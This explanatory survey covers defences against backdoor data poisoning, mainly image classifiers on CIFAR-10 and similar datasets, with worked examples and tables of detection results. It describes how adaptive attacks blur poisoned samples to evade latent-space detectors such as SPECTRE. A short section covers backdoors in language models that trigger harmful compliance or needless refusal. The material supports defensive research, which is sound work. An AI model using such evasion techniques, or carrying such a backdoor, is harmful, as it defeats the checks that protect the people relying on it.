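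Now suppose the birds vary ten times as much horizontally, perhaps because some are flying and others are perched, so they are at (±10, ±1). The trucks haven't moved. The horizontal variance is 80 and the vertical variance is still 4.8, so the top direction is horizontal. Every bird scores 100 and both trucks score 0, so the method deletes three birds and keeps the trucks.

Clustering also fails in the wide class. 2-means splits the images into the two groups that most reduce the sum of squared distances between the images and their group's centre. In the narrow class, separating the trucks from the birds reduces this sum by 40, while separating left from right, with one truck on each side, reduces it by only 6.4. In the wide class the reductions are 40 and 640, so 2-means separates left from right.

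**Whitening** fixes this by rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction. The clean birds have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Dividing the coordinates by these numbers puts the birds back at (±1, ±1) and leaves the trucks at (0, 5), as in the first picture.

But the defender doesn't know which images are clean. The standard deviations calculated from all ten images are √80 and √4.8, and the trucks inflate the second. Rescaling by these values makes the variance 1 in every direction, so no top direction remains.

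| Bird class | Top direction | Scores of birds | Score of trucks | Reduction from splitting off trucks | Reduction from splitting left from right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | vertical | 0 or 4 | 16 | 40 | 6.4 |
| Wide | horizontal | 100 | 0 | 40 | 640 |
| Wide, whitened using all images | none | – | – | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Wide, whitened using clean images | vertical | 0 or 4 | 16 | 40 | 6.4 |

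Chen and colleagues found that independent component analysis (ICA) worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), possibly because ICA normally whitens the features based on all images, whereas PCA doesn't rescale them.

A low poisoning rate makes clustering even harder. Splitting off a share *p* of the images at distance *D* reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by *p*(1 − *p*)*D*². Cutting a normally distributed class in half along its widest direction, where its standard deviation is σ, reduces it by about 0.64σ². If 15% of the class is poisoned, splitting off the poisoned samples gives the larger reduction once they are more than about 2.2σ away. The 75 patched trucks would have to be more than about 6.6σ away. Chen and colleagues tested only classes with roughly 10% or more poisoned samples, so their near-perfect results are weak evidence of how well clustering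 detects an attack this small.

### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that real features often behave like the wide class. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 125 poisoned samples and a single-pixel trigger, Spectral Signatures removed only clean images. The attack success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining, although some of the increase may be chance variation between training runs.

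SPECTRE estimates the statistics of the clean images from the contaminated class. It first reduces the features to *k* dimensions, because a class of 5,000 images is far too small to estimate how 4,096 features vary together. It then uses a robust estimator, which repeatedly discards the points that distort the covariance most and calculates it again from the rest. With the resulting average μ and covariance Σ, it whitens every image's features *h*:

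*z* = Σ^(−1/2) (*h* − μ).

The final step is to score the whitened features. If all the poisoned samples lie in one direction, the top direction is enough, but some attacks spread them over several. SPECTRE therefore adapts a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which penalises points that create unusually large variance in any direction:

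score = *z*ᵀ*Qz* / trace(*Q*), with *Q* = exp( α(*C* − *I*) / (‖*C*‖ − 1) ).

*C* is the covariance of all the whitened features, including the poisoned ones, ‖*C*‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and *I* is the identity matrix. Directions without poison should have a variance of about 1. If three directions have variances of 3, 2 and 1, then α = 4, the setting Hayase and colleagues used, gives them exponents of 4, 2 and 0, and 87%, 12% and 2% of the weight. Setting α = 0 would weight all directions equally, while a very large α would put nearly all the weight on the top direction, the one with the largest variance. In a test with 500 poisoned samples, scoring samples by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, equal weights missed three, and α = 4 missed none.

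The table shows how many poisoned samples each method removed on CIFAR-10 when it could delete 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned sample carries one of three pixels, and triggered inputs carry all three.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | ASR without defence | Removed by clustering | Removed by Spectral Signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
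| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 375 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 11 | 0 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 204 | 147 | 486 |
| Periodic stripes | 500 | 98% | 151 | 19 | 493 |
| Periodic stripes | 125 | 91% | 16 | 0 | 123 |
| Label-consistent patch | 125 | 84% | 17 | 1 | 125 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Activation Clustering, because Hayase and colleagues replaced ICA with PCA. But they also helped it by identifying which of its two groups contained more poison, which a real defender wouldn't know.

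Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test of the 125 single-pixel samples, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening was enough to find all 125 samples with the label-consistent patch.

The choice of *k* also matters. If it is too small, the direction of the poison may be missing, and if it is too large, the clean features no longer resemble the normal distribution that the estimator assumes. With *k* fixed at 100, SPECTRE removed only 4% of the poisoned samples in the worst case. SPECTRE therefore tries many values and keeps the one with the highest average score, which raised the worst case to 87%. It also uses this average to identify the target class, and did so correctly for every attack with an ASR above 33%.

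Most of these tests added mislabelled trucks to the deer class. Hayase and colleagues also tried nine other pairs of classes with 125 three-pixel samples. For three of those pairs, SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned sample. For dogs labelled as cats, the ASR was 67% after the defence. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined.

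### SCAn and Beatrix

SCAn, the detector in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), takes its idea of normal variation from other classes as well. It treats an image's features as the sum of two parts:

features(*x*) = centre of the class + variation within the class.

The centre represents what birds have in common, while the variation covers things like pose and lighting. SCAn assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate this distribution from many classes with the help of some clean images. It then tests whether one centre or two better explains the images labelled "bird".

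In the two-dimensional example, suppose trucks and frogs also vary by about 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. A horizontal gap of 20 between two groups of birds is then unremarkable, but a vertical gap of 5 stands out. Measured relative to this variation, giving the patched trucks their own centre improves the fit by 40, compared with 6.4 for separate left and right centres, as in the last row of the earlier table. SCAn flags a class if a second centre improves its fit far more than it does for other classes.

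The paper tests SCAn on TaCT, a source-specific attack whose trigger works only on one source class. In the running example, such a patch would make the network classify trucks as birds but still classify frogs as frogs. The training set also contains patched images from other classes with their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the patch alone. SCAn defeated TaCT. Two other defences barely affected it on CIFAR-10, where one lowered its average ASR from 76% to 74% and the other from 98% to 92%.

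Beatrix looks at which activations occur together. A convolutional layer produces several feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of maps position by position and adds up the results:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ over positions of (map *i* × map *j*).

If one feature map has the values (1, 0, 1) at three positions and another has (0, 1, 0), the Gram matrix entry for the pair is 0. If a trigger changes the second map to (1, 0, 0), its average stays the same but the entry becomes 1. A detector that uses only average activations would miss this change. Beatrix also calculates Gram matrices from higher powers of the activations, which emphasise strong responses, and compares each entry with its usual range for clean images of the same class.

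### What each method needs

| Method | Sign of poisoning | Suspect training set | Clean images | Guess at the number of poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Class splits into two distinct groups | Yes | No | Only when judging groups by size |
| Spectral Signatures | Large projection on the top direction | Yes | No | Yes, an upper limit |
| SPECTRE | Unusual features after robust whitening | Yes | No | Yes |
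| SCAn | Two centres fit much better than one | Yes | A small set | No |
| Beatrix | Unusual combinations of activations | No, it can also check new inputs | A small set | No |

The defender's estimate of the number of poisoned samples matters because Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE remove 1.5 times that number of images. If the defender expects 40 poisoned samples and there are 75, the methods remove 60 images and miss at least 15 poisoned ones, even with a perfect ranking. If the defender expects 500, the methods delete hundreds of clean images from a class with little or no poison.

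Abbasi and colleagues consider filters of this kind effective against many attacks that use patches or false labels. When an attacker writes a backdoor directly into a network's weights, there may be no poisoned samples to find, so they recommend checking where the network came from.

### The effect of the defender's own augmentation

The defender chooses how to train the network whose features the detector examines, and augmentation changes those features. Random flips and crops move or remove the trigger, which could weaken its signal. But they also make individual images harder to memorise, which could make the network rely more on the trigger.

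TaCT is a demanding test because it forces the network to use the source object as well as the trigger. Qi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation and plotted its features in two dimensions. TaCT's poisoned samples still formed a visibly separate group. Using the true division into clean and poisoned samples, they measured a silhouette score of 0.29 for TaCT and 0.47 for an ordinary patch, so TaCT reduces the separation without removing it. (These scores aren't comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who used the groups that 2-means had found.)

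Spectral Signatures also works with augmentation. In Tran and colleagues' standard training, augmentation flipped and shifted the trigger along with the image, and their method still found most poisoned samples in the latent space. Switching augmentation off did not make the poisoned samples detectable from the pixels alone.

Augmentation can change detection rates considerably, so Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without it and reported whichever result was better for the defence. A real defender can't choose this way without knowing which samples are poisoned, so the reported rates are upper limits. Qi and colleagues did not publish the two sets of results separately, so it is unclear how large the effect is and when augmentation helps.

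A defender can use one network for detection and deploy another. For example, they could train one network with augmentation and another without it, remove the images that either one flags, and then train the final network however they like. This would avoid relying on a single augmentation setting, but it would require more training and delete more clean images.

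## Does latent-space detection hold up against attacks designed to avoid it?

The main latent-space detectors often fail against attacks designed to avoid them. In the best-known test, SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned samples from six standard attacks, but at most 7% from two adaptive ones. The failure depends partly on the network and the dataset. Several newer detectors find most of the poisoned samples from these adaptive attacks, but the newer detectors can fail in other ways, and some of their tests leave out the conditions in which the adaptive attacks are hardest to detect.

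### Two attacks that blur the groups

Earlier attacks made triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart in latent space, but they required the attacker to control training. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can only poison the data could do the same. They built two adaptive attacks, one using a blended picture as the trigger and the other using patches, and compared them with six standard attacks.

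The experiments used a ResNet-20, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack placed 150 poisoned samples in the target class, or 0.3% of the training set. These samples had false labels, except in the label-consistent attack. The table gives the share of poisoned samples each detector removed, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the silhouette score for the true division into clean and poisoned samples.

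| Attack | ASR without defence | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Sample-specific | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| Input-aware | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
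| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

SPECTRE stopped every standard attack, but after it filtered the data for the adaptive patch attack, the retrained network still assigned 94.8% of triggered inputs to the target class. Spectral Signatures did slightly better against the two adaptive attacks but left attack success rates of 62.0% and 93.1%. Activation Clustering and SCAn found none of the poisoned samples.

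Activation Clustering was already unreliable against standard attacks. It found none of the poisoned samples when the trigger was a blended picture, a type of trigger from 2017. The poisoned samples made up only about 3% of their class. By the calculation in the previous section, 2-means would separate them from the rest only if they were nearly five standard deviations away.

The values near 33% and 67% are probably averages of all-or-nothing results. If Activation Clustering found every label-consistent sample in one run and none in the other two, the average would be 33.3%. The average attack success rate (ASR) after retraining would then be about 63%, close to the measured 62.2%. A defender who trains one network would therefore probably detect either all of these samples or none.

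The share of samples removed is also a poor predictor of the ASR after retraining. Spectral Signatures left about 18 of the 150 input-aware samples on average, and the ASR after retraining was still 72%. It left about 55 of the sample-specific ones, but the ASR fell to 1%.

### Why the separation shrank

In an ordinary attack, the trigger alone decides the label, so the network learns a strong response to it that sets the poisoned samples apart. Qi and colleagues designed the poisoned data so that the trigger no longer decided the label alone. The network then had to use the rest of the image as well, and its representation of a patched truck kept more truck features. The triggers also varied from sample to sample, which made the poisoned samples less likely to cluster in latent space.

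In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the birds were at (±1, ±1), about 1.4 from their centre, and both patched trucks were at (0, 5). Suppose an adaptive attack moves the trucks to (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Each truck is now about 1.6 from the centre, in a different direction. Even after whitening based on the true statistics of the clean birds, a detector would find little to distinguish the trucks from the birds.

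The attack needed both varied triggers and a weakened link between trigger and label. When Qi and colleagues varied the triggers but let the trigger determine the label, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisoned samples, and retraining reduced the ASR to 9%. When they weakened the link but didn't vary the triggers, SPECTRE removed only 28%, but the attack was also much weaker, with an ASR of 52% before the defence and 33% after it.

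Other explanations fit the results less well. Using fewer poisoned samples was not enough to avoid detection, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of them in an ordinary blended attack with only 50. Nor were the particular patches responsible, since SPECTRE removed 95% of the poisoned samples in an attack where the same patches determined the label.

The adaptive attacks alter more training images than the table suggests, because some of the altered images keep their true labels. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the standard attacks with 300 poisoned samples, the number of images the adaptive blend attack alters. This made the standard attacks easier to detect, and SPECTRE removed at least 98.7% of the poisoned samples.

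### Where the adaptive attacks reach their limits

The adaptive attacks stay hidden only when the number of poisoned samples is moderate. They become much easier to detect with about 1,000 mislabelled samples. Qi and colleagues explain that so many examples make the trigger stand out statistically, and the network learns a strong response to it despite the attempt to disguise it.

Avoiding detection can also make an attack less effective. The adaptive blend attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. As Qi and colleagues weakened the link between trigger and label further, the ASR fell to 57%. The adaptive patch attack did not lose effectiveness on CIFAR-10, but its ASR was only 63% on traffic signs.

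Attacks designed to avoid detection bring poisoned and clean samples much closer together in latent space than standard attacks do, but the distributions of the two groups still differ. Qi and colleagues showed this by using labels that marked each sample as poisoned or clean to find the straight boundary that best separated the groups. A real defender doesn't have these labels and so can't draw the same boundary, but a better detector could use the remaining difference.

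An attack that avoids latent-space detectors may still fail against other defences. When STRIP was used to screen inputs to the trained network, it flagged 99.9% of those with the adaptive patch trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The attacker can respond with a weaker trigger at test time, and one such trigger reduced the share flagged to 35% but lowered the attack success rate to 60%. STRIP flagged only 7.4% of inputs with the adaptive blend trigger, a smaller share than it flagged among clean inputs.

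SPECTRE's failure also depends on the network the defender uses for detection. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the ResNet-20. SPECTRE then found 77.8% of the poisoned samples in the adaptive patch attack and 90.2% in the adaptive blend attack. After retraining, the ASRs were 1.1% and 3.9%.

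The larger network separated the two groups more clearly in a plot of its features. But SPECTRE also deleted 2% of the clean images in this test, compared with 0.5% in the earlier one, so some of the improvement may come from letting it delete more. Size alone also isn't enough, since in the original study SPECTRE removed no poisoned samples when the network was a VGG-16, which has as many features in its last hidden layer as a ResNet-18.

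The dataset matters at least as much. On traffic signs, SPECTRE with a ResNet-18 found none of the poisoned samples from either adaptive attack, from TaCT, or from WaNet, which was not designed to avoid latent-space detection. On that dataset, the defender can't rely on latent separability even when the attacker doesn't try to suppress it.

### Confusion Training

The detectors discussed so far rely on poisoned samples standing out in a network trained in the usual way. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, control over training. A detection network doesn't have to be accurate, so the defender can train it specifically to expose poisoned samples.

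Their method, Confusion Training, makes the network forget how to recognise ordinary objects but not how to recognise the trigger. It needs a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main tests. The defender first trains a network normally on the suspect data, then continues training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels, and the other contains clean images with random wrong labels:

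loss = ( loss on suspect batch + (λ − 1) · loss on mislabelled clean batch ) / λ.

With λ = 11, for example, the mislabelled batch counts ten times as much as the suspect one. The network can't memorise the wrong labels because they change at every step. A clean truck may be labelled "frog" in one step and "ship" in the next, which breaks the connection between wheels and "truck". The connection between the patch and "bird" remains because no clean image contains the patch.

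The defender then checks which training images still receive their given labels. The network no longer recognises most real birds, but it still labels patched trucks "bird", so agreement with the given label indicates poisoning. The method repeats this several times, discarding the images with the highest loss each round, so poisoned samples make up a growing share of the remaining data.

The table compares Confusion Training with SPECTRE on the two adaptive attacks, using a ResNet-18 for both.

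| Dataset and attack | Poison found by SPECTRE | Poison found by Confusion Training | Clean images removed by Confusion Training | ASR after Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patch | 77.8% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive blend | 90.2% | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, adaptive patch | 0% | 94.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs, adaptive blend | 0% | 98.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

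Confusion Training also found at least 96% of the poisoned samples in the other attacks on these datasets. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1.3 million images, it found more than 99% of the poisoned samples in three standard attacks and removed only 0.1% of the clean images. The defender can use a small network to clean the data, then train a larger one on it. When Qi and colleagues did this with a vision transformer, the ASR was zero.

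The method depends on having enough clean images and a suitable network. With only 250 clean images, it removed up to 21% of the clean training data and found 84% of the samples in the adaptive patch attack. Even then, the attack success rate after retraining was at most about 5%. With a VGG-16 or a DenseNet-121, results varied widely and the method often failed, which Qi and colleagues attribute to these networks being harder to train.

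Confusion Training relies on the network still being able to fit the poisoned samples after it has lost its ordinary knowledge. Attackers could try to make the backdoor depend on that knowledge. In an *all-to-all* attack, for example, the trigger makes the network label each image as the next class in the list, so the network has to recognise the object to choose the wrong label. Confusion Training detected 86.6% of the poisoned samples in such an attack, and the attack success rate after retraining was 5.7%. Against a rotation trigger, which adds no foreign pattern to the image, it detected 83.6%.

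Qi and colleagues present Confusion Training as an empirical defence without a guarantee, and they expect stronger attacks. It has since failed against Grond, a 2025 attack designed to leave little trace of the backdoor in the network's weights.

### Looking at every layer

All-to-all attacks are a problem for many other detectors. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested these attacks along with *untargeted* attacks, in which the attacker gives poisoned samples random wrong labels so that triggered inputs will receive any wrong label.

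Many defences assume that the trigger is easier to learn than the object. Hou and colleagues checked this by tracking the first ten epochs of training. In the ordinary attacks with one target class, the attack success rate (ASR) quickly approached 100%. In the other two kinds of attack, it rose more slowly than clean accuracy, and for untargeted attacks it stayed near zero.

The table shows the share of poisoned samples detected on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. Each cell gives the lowest and highest results across seven or eight attacks. SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC both detect poisoned samples by their unusually steady predictions.

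| Detector | One target class | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0–99.9% | 0–0.04% | 0–0.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 26–100% | 4–33% | 6–16% |
| IBD-PSC | 99.98–100% | 8–35% | 3–9% |
| Confusion Training | 0–100% | 0.4–16% | 0.1–10% |
| FLARE | 98–100% | 96–100% | 81–100% |

SCALE-UP barely distinguished poisoned samples from clean images in an all-to-all patch attack, flagging 20.4% of the poisoned samples and 19.9% of the clean ones. In an all-to-all attack that used a blended picture as the trigger, it flagged clean images more often than poisoned ones (28.0% versus 4.3%). This makes sense because the wrong label in an all-to-all attack depends on the image's true class, which the network can no longer recognise if brightening erases the object.

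In the all-to-all and untargeted attacks, Activation Clustering found almost no poisoned samples but usually deleted about 10% of the clean images. Accuracy after retraining usually fell by about ten percentage points, which would fit the loss of one of the ten classes.

Hou and colleagues' results for Confusion Training conflict with those of its inventors. The inventors reported that it found 86.6% of the poisoned samples in an all-to-all patch attack, whereas Hou and colleagues report 4.1%. The inventors used a poisoning rate of 1% and Hou and colleagues used 10%, but neither paper tests whether that explains the gap. In a label-consistent attack with one target class, Confusion Training found every poisoned sample in one paper and none in the other. These large differences suggest that Confusion Training is sensitive to how researchers set it up.

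Hou and colleagues also looked at where in the network the groups separate. In the all-to-all patch attack, poisoned and clean samples were clearly apart in some shallow and middle layers but mixed in the deeper ones. A detector that examines only the last hidden layer, as Activation Clustering does, misses this. Their own detector, FLARE, therefore uses all the hidden layers:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each feature map, convert the activations into measures of how typical they are for that map, and keep the least typical value.
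2. Join these values from all layers into one long list per image, then compress the lists to a few numbers each.
3. Cluster all the images together, without dividing them by label. If the clean images break up into many groups, leave out the last layer and try again, because the last layers separate the classes most strongly.
4. Split the data into two clusters and flag the more *stable* one.

Stability measures how long a cluster holds together as the algorithm demands that its members be closer to each other:

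stability = density at which the cluster breaks up − density at which it first appears.

Density here is 1 divided by the distance allowed between neighbours, and a cluster's stability is the density at which it breaks up minus the density at which it appears. A cluster that appears at a distance of 2 and breaks up at 0.25 has a stability of 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If the other cluster also appears at 2 but breaks up at 1, its stability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. FLARE would flag the first cluster, because images that share a trigger should form a tight group, while clean images of many kinds should form a loose one.

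FLARE needs no images known to be clean, and on CIFAR-10 it added three minutes to about 23 minutes of training. In most of the tests above, it removed almost no clean images. However, it is sensitive to the threshold for deciding that the clean images form a cohesive group. When Hou and colleagues set this threshold too high, FLARE deleted between 34% and 41% of the clean images in some attacks.

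Against the adaptive patch attack, FLARE found 92.1% of the poisoned samples and removed 1.05% of the clean images. But this test used a poisoning rate of 10%, or about 5,000 samples, whereas the attack was designed for about 150 and is much less well hidden at 1,000. So the result doesn't show that FLARE would find the attack at the low rates where it is most dangerous. Hou and colleagues tested five other attacks at rates as low as 2%, and FLARE still found nearly all the poisoned samples.

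### Following an input through the layers

Topological evolution dynamics (TED) tracks how an input's neighbours change between layers, instead of collecting unusual values from each layer. At each layer, it ranks other samples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class.

Suppose the network has four layers and predicts "bird" for two inputs. For a real bird, the nearest other bird might rank 2nd, 1st, 1st and 1st among its neighbours in the four layers. A patched truck still looks like a truck in the early layers, so its nearest bird might rank 60th, 45th, 12th and 1st. The two inputs have the same rank in the last layer but different ranks in the earlier ones. TED uses ranks because they don't depend on the scale of each layer's features.

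Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, found that the two adaptive attacks also defeat TED. When the trigger has less influence on the label, the changes in each layer can be too small to detect. TED gives every layer equal weight, so layers with little information can mask those that still separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

TED-LaST gives more weight to the layers that separate inputs best and makes more use of class labels. Mo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class version of ImageNet. They included the two adaptive attacks and stronger versions in which the same trigger can lead to different target classes. In every test, precision (the share of flagged inputs that carried a trigger) was above 90%, and the F1 score was above 85%. The F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of triggered inputs that the detector finds:

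F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If a detector with an F1 score of 85% had 100% precision, its recall would be 0.85/(2 − 0.85), or 74%, so it would miss about a quarter of triggered inputs. Precision would also be lower in use than in the test if triggered inputs were rarer in use.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also examines every layer, checking whether an input stays within a tube-shaped neighbourhood around the region where normal features lie. This suits features that lie along a curve, where straight-line distance from the centre can be misleading. For example, a point in the middle of a ring is close to the average of the ring's points but far from all of them.

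### Measuring influence instead of distance

If an attacker can reduce the distance between poisoned and clean samples, a detector can instead measure something harder to suppress. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly one latent representation dominates another when the two compete for the network's output. It checks whole networks, not individual samples. It is meant for someone who has downloaded a finished network and has no data, so it also covers attackers who controlled training.

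Let *v*_b and *v*_k be latent representations that the final part of the network assigns to classes *b* and *k*. BARBIE mixes them and finds the smallest share of *v*_k that changes the output to *k*. This is the *relative competition score*:

RCS(*b* → *k*) = smallest β for which classifier( (1 − β)*v*_b + β*v*_k ) = *k*.

Suppose the network has two features and predicts "bird" when the first is larger and "truck" when the second is. A bird at (6, 0) and a truck at (0, 4) give the mixture (6(1 − β), 4β). The second feature becomes larger once β exceeds 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If a trigger strengthens the bird features to (16, 0), the score rises to 0.8, because it takes a larger share of the truck to outweigh them.

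In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the target class had an average score of 0.52 in a clean network and 0.65 in one with an ordinary patch backdoor. The average was lower with a sample-specific backdoor (0.17) and with the adaptive patch attack (0.35). The ordinary trigger dominates other representations, while the better-hidden ones are unusually easy to dominate, so BARBIE treats both high and low scores as suspicious.

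The defender has no images to produce these representations from, so BARBIE constructs them from the network itself. For each class, it searches for one set of representations that maximises that class's score and another that also minimises the scores of all other classes. It then calculates several statistics from the competition scores and compares them with the range that clean networks produce.

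Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 networks with 14 kinds of attack. It detected an average of 99.98% of the networks with adaptive backdoors, with few false alarms. The adaptive attacks included ones that made the latent representations unusually similar or diverse. A positive result is a reason to reject the network, but it doesn't identify the poisoned samples, so a defender who wants to clean a dataset still needs a method such as Confusion Training or FLARE.

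*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* looks for poisoned samples by tracing how much each training sample affects the network's parameters, instead of examining latent representations. This raised the silhouette score by an average of 122%. An increase of that size would lift the adaptive patch attack's score from 0.09 to about 0.19, which is still below the ordinary blended attack's 0.26.

### Language models

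Latent detectors have also been evaded in language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that detectors with an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple trigger did worse on a model trained to avoid them.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They looked for internal features that different backdoors share, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and others made it misjudge the sentiment of a text or give harmful advice about particular countries.

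A small set of features was active across all these behaviours. It appeared in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, whether the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning or by editing the weights directly. Classifiers trained on these features also recognised kinds of backdoor missing from their training data, and did so better than classifiers that used the raw activations.

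Mahmoud and colleagues also removed the shared features from the model's activations during training, which suppressed backdoor formation. This suggests that the features help the backdoors work, which would make them harder for an attacker to avoid than features that are only by-products. But a backdoor that is new to a classifier is an easier test than one designed to evade it, as the results with SPECTRE show for images.

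## Can any of these defences be guaranteed to work?

No defence is guaranteed to stop every backdoor, and such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. Existing guarantees depend on assumptions about the data, the trigger or the number of poisoned samples, and the proofs often don't fully cover the practical versions of the defences. Nobody has proved that real networks respond differently to augmentation when a trigger is present, or that poisoned samples form a separate group in latent space.

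### When a trigger is just another feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* illustrates the basic problem with an experiment on ImageNet. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat images without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger.

Now suppose that nobody tampered with the data, and the hats are there because people like to photograph cats in hats. The training set could be exactly the same. A detector that has only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. To tell the cases apart, the defender needs to know something else, such as how often cats really wear hats.

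Some triggers occur in ordinary data without an attacker. In ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to an image of something else can change its predicted label to "tennis ball". In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to an image of an animal makes the prediction "deer" more likely.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. It has to work for every possible clean distribution and every attack whose samples barely overlap with the clean data. If the number of possible images is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of distribution and attack. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, an error rate of 10% would require at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images.

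An artificial example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, and poisoned samples over a secret thousandth of them. Unless the training set is so large that some arrangement appears twice, nothing in it reveals which arrangements make up that thousandth.

Real photographs are far more regular than random pixels, so the theorem doesn't rule out good detectors for them. It does mean that a successful detector must rely on some assumption about the images or the attack. Pichler and colleagues extend the result to input-level detection.

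### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since an assumption is unavoidable, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes one tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Its strength is the effect of one more training image that has it:

strength at *k* = average output with *k* + 1 such images in training − average output with *k*.

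The output measures how strongly the network favours the given label on images with the feature. For a backdoor to work, this output must rise from low with no poisoned samples to high with all of them, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's.

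To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image influences the output for every other one. The strength of any group of images is then approximately

average over images *z* in the group of (average influence of the group on *z* − average influence of all other images on *z*).

If patched trucks raise one another's output for "bird" by 0.04 on average and other images have no effect, the group's strength is 0.04. The paper proves that if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the influence estimates are accurate, the strongest group of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned samples.

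Finding that group is computationally intractable in general, and the defender doesn't know its size. The practical detector therefore uses a search that the proof doesn't cover. It tries several sizes, starts from many random points and flags the images that appear most often in the best groups.

The detector still did well on eight attacks, half of them clean-label, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the networks, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% for every attack. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

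In one setting, however, the assumption failed at first. With 5% of the training set poisoned, half of the poisoned samples were enough to plant the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect. The measured strength was close to zero and separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised this to 0.99. But the researchers recognised the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would not know this, so could not compute the AUROC, and would also have to train the 100,000 networks.

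### Assuming that clean and poisoned data don't help each other

A cheaper method starts from the idea that studying real birds doesn't help a network learn that patched trucks are "birds", and the reverse. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, make this precise with a quantity they call the self-expansion error. To compute it for a set *S*, one trains on a random part of *S*, measures the error on all of *S*, and averages over many such draws. A second set *T* is *incompatible* with *S* if mixing it into the training data doesn't reduce the error on *S*:

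error(*S*) ≤ error(*S*, with *T* mixed in).

Suppose a training set contains 100 real birds and 20 patched trucks. The error is 8% for the birds when they are trained alone and 5% for the trucks when they are trained alone. When the two groups are trained together, the error rises to 10% for the birds and 30% for the trucks, so the mixed set's error is (100 × 10% + 20 × 30%)/120, or 13.3%.

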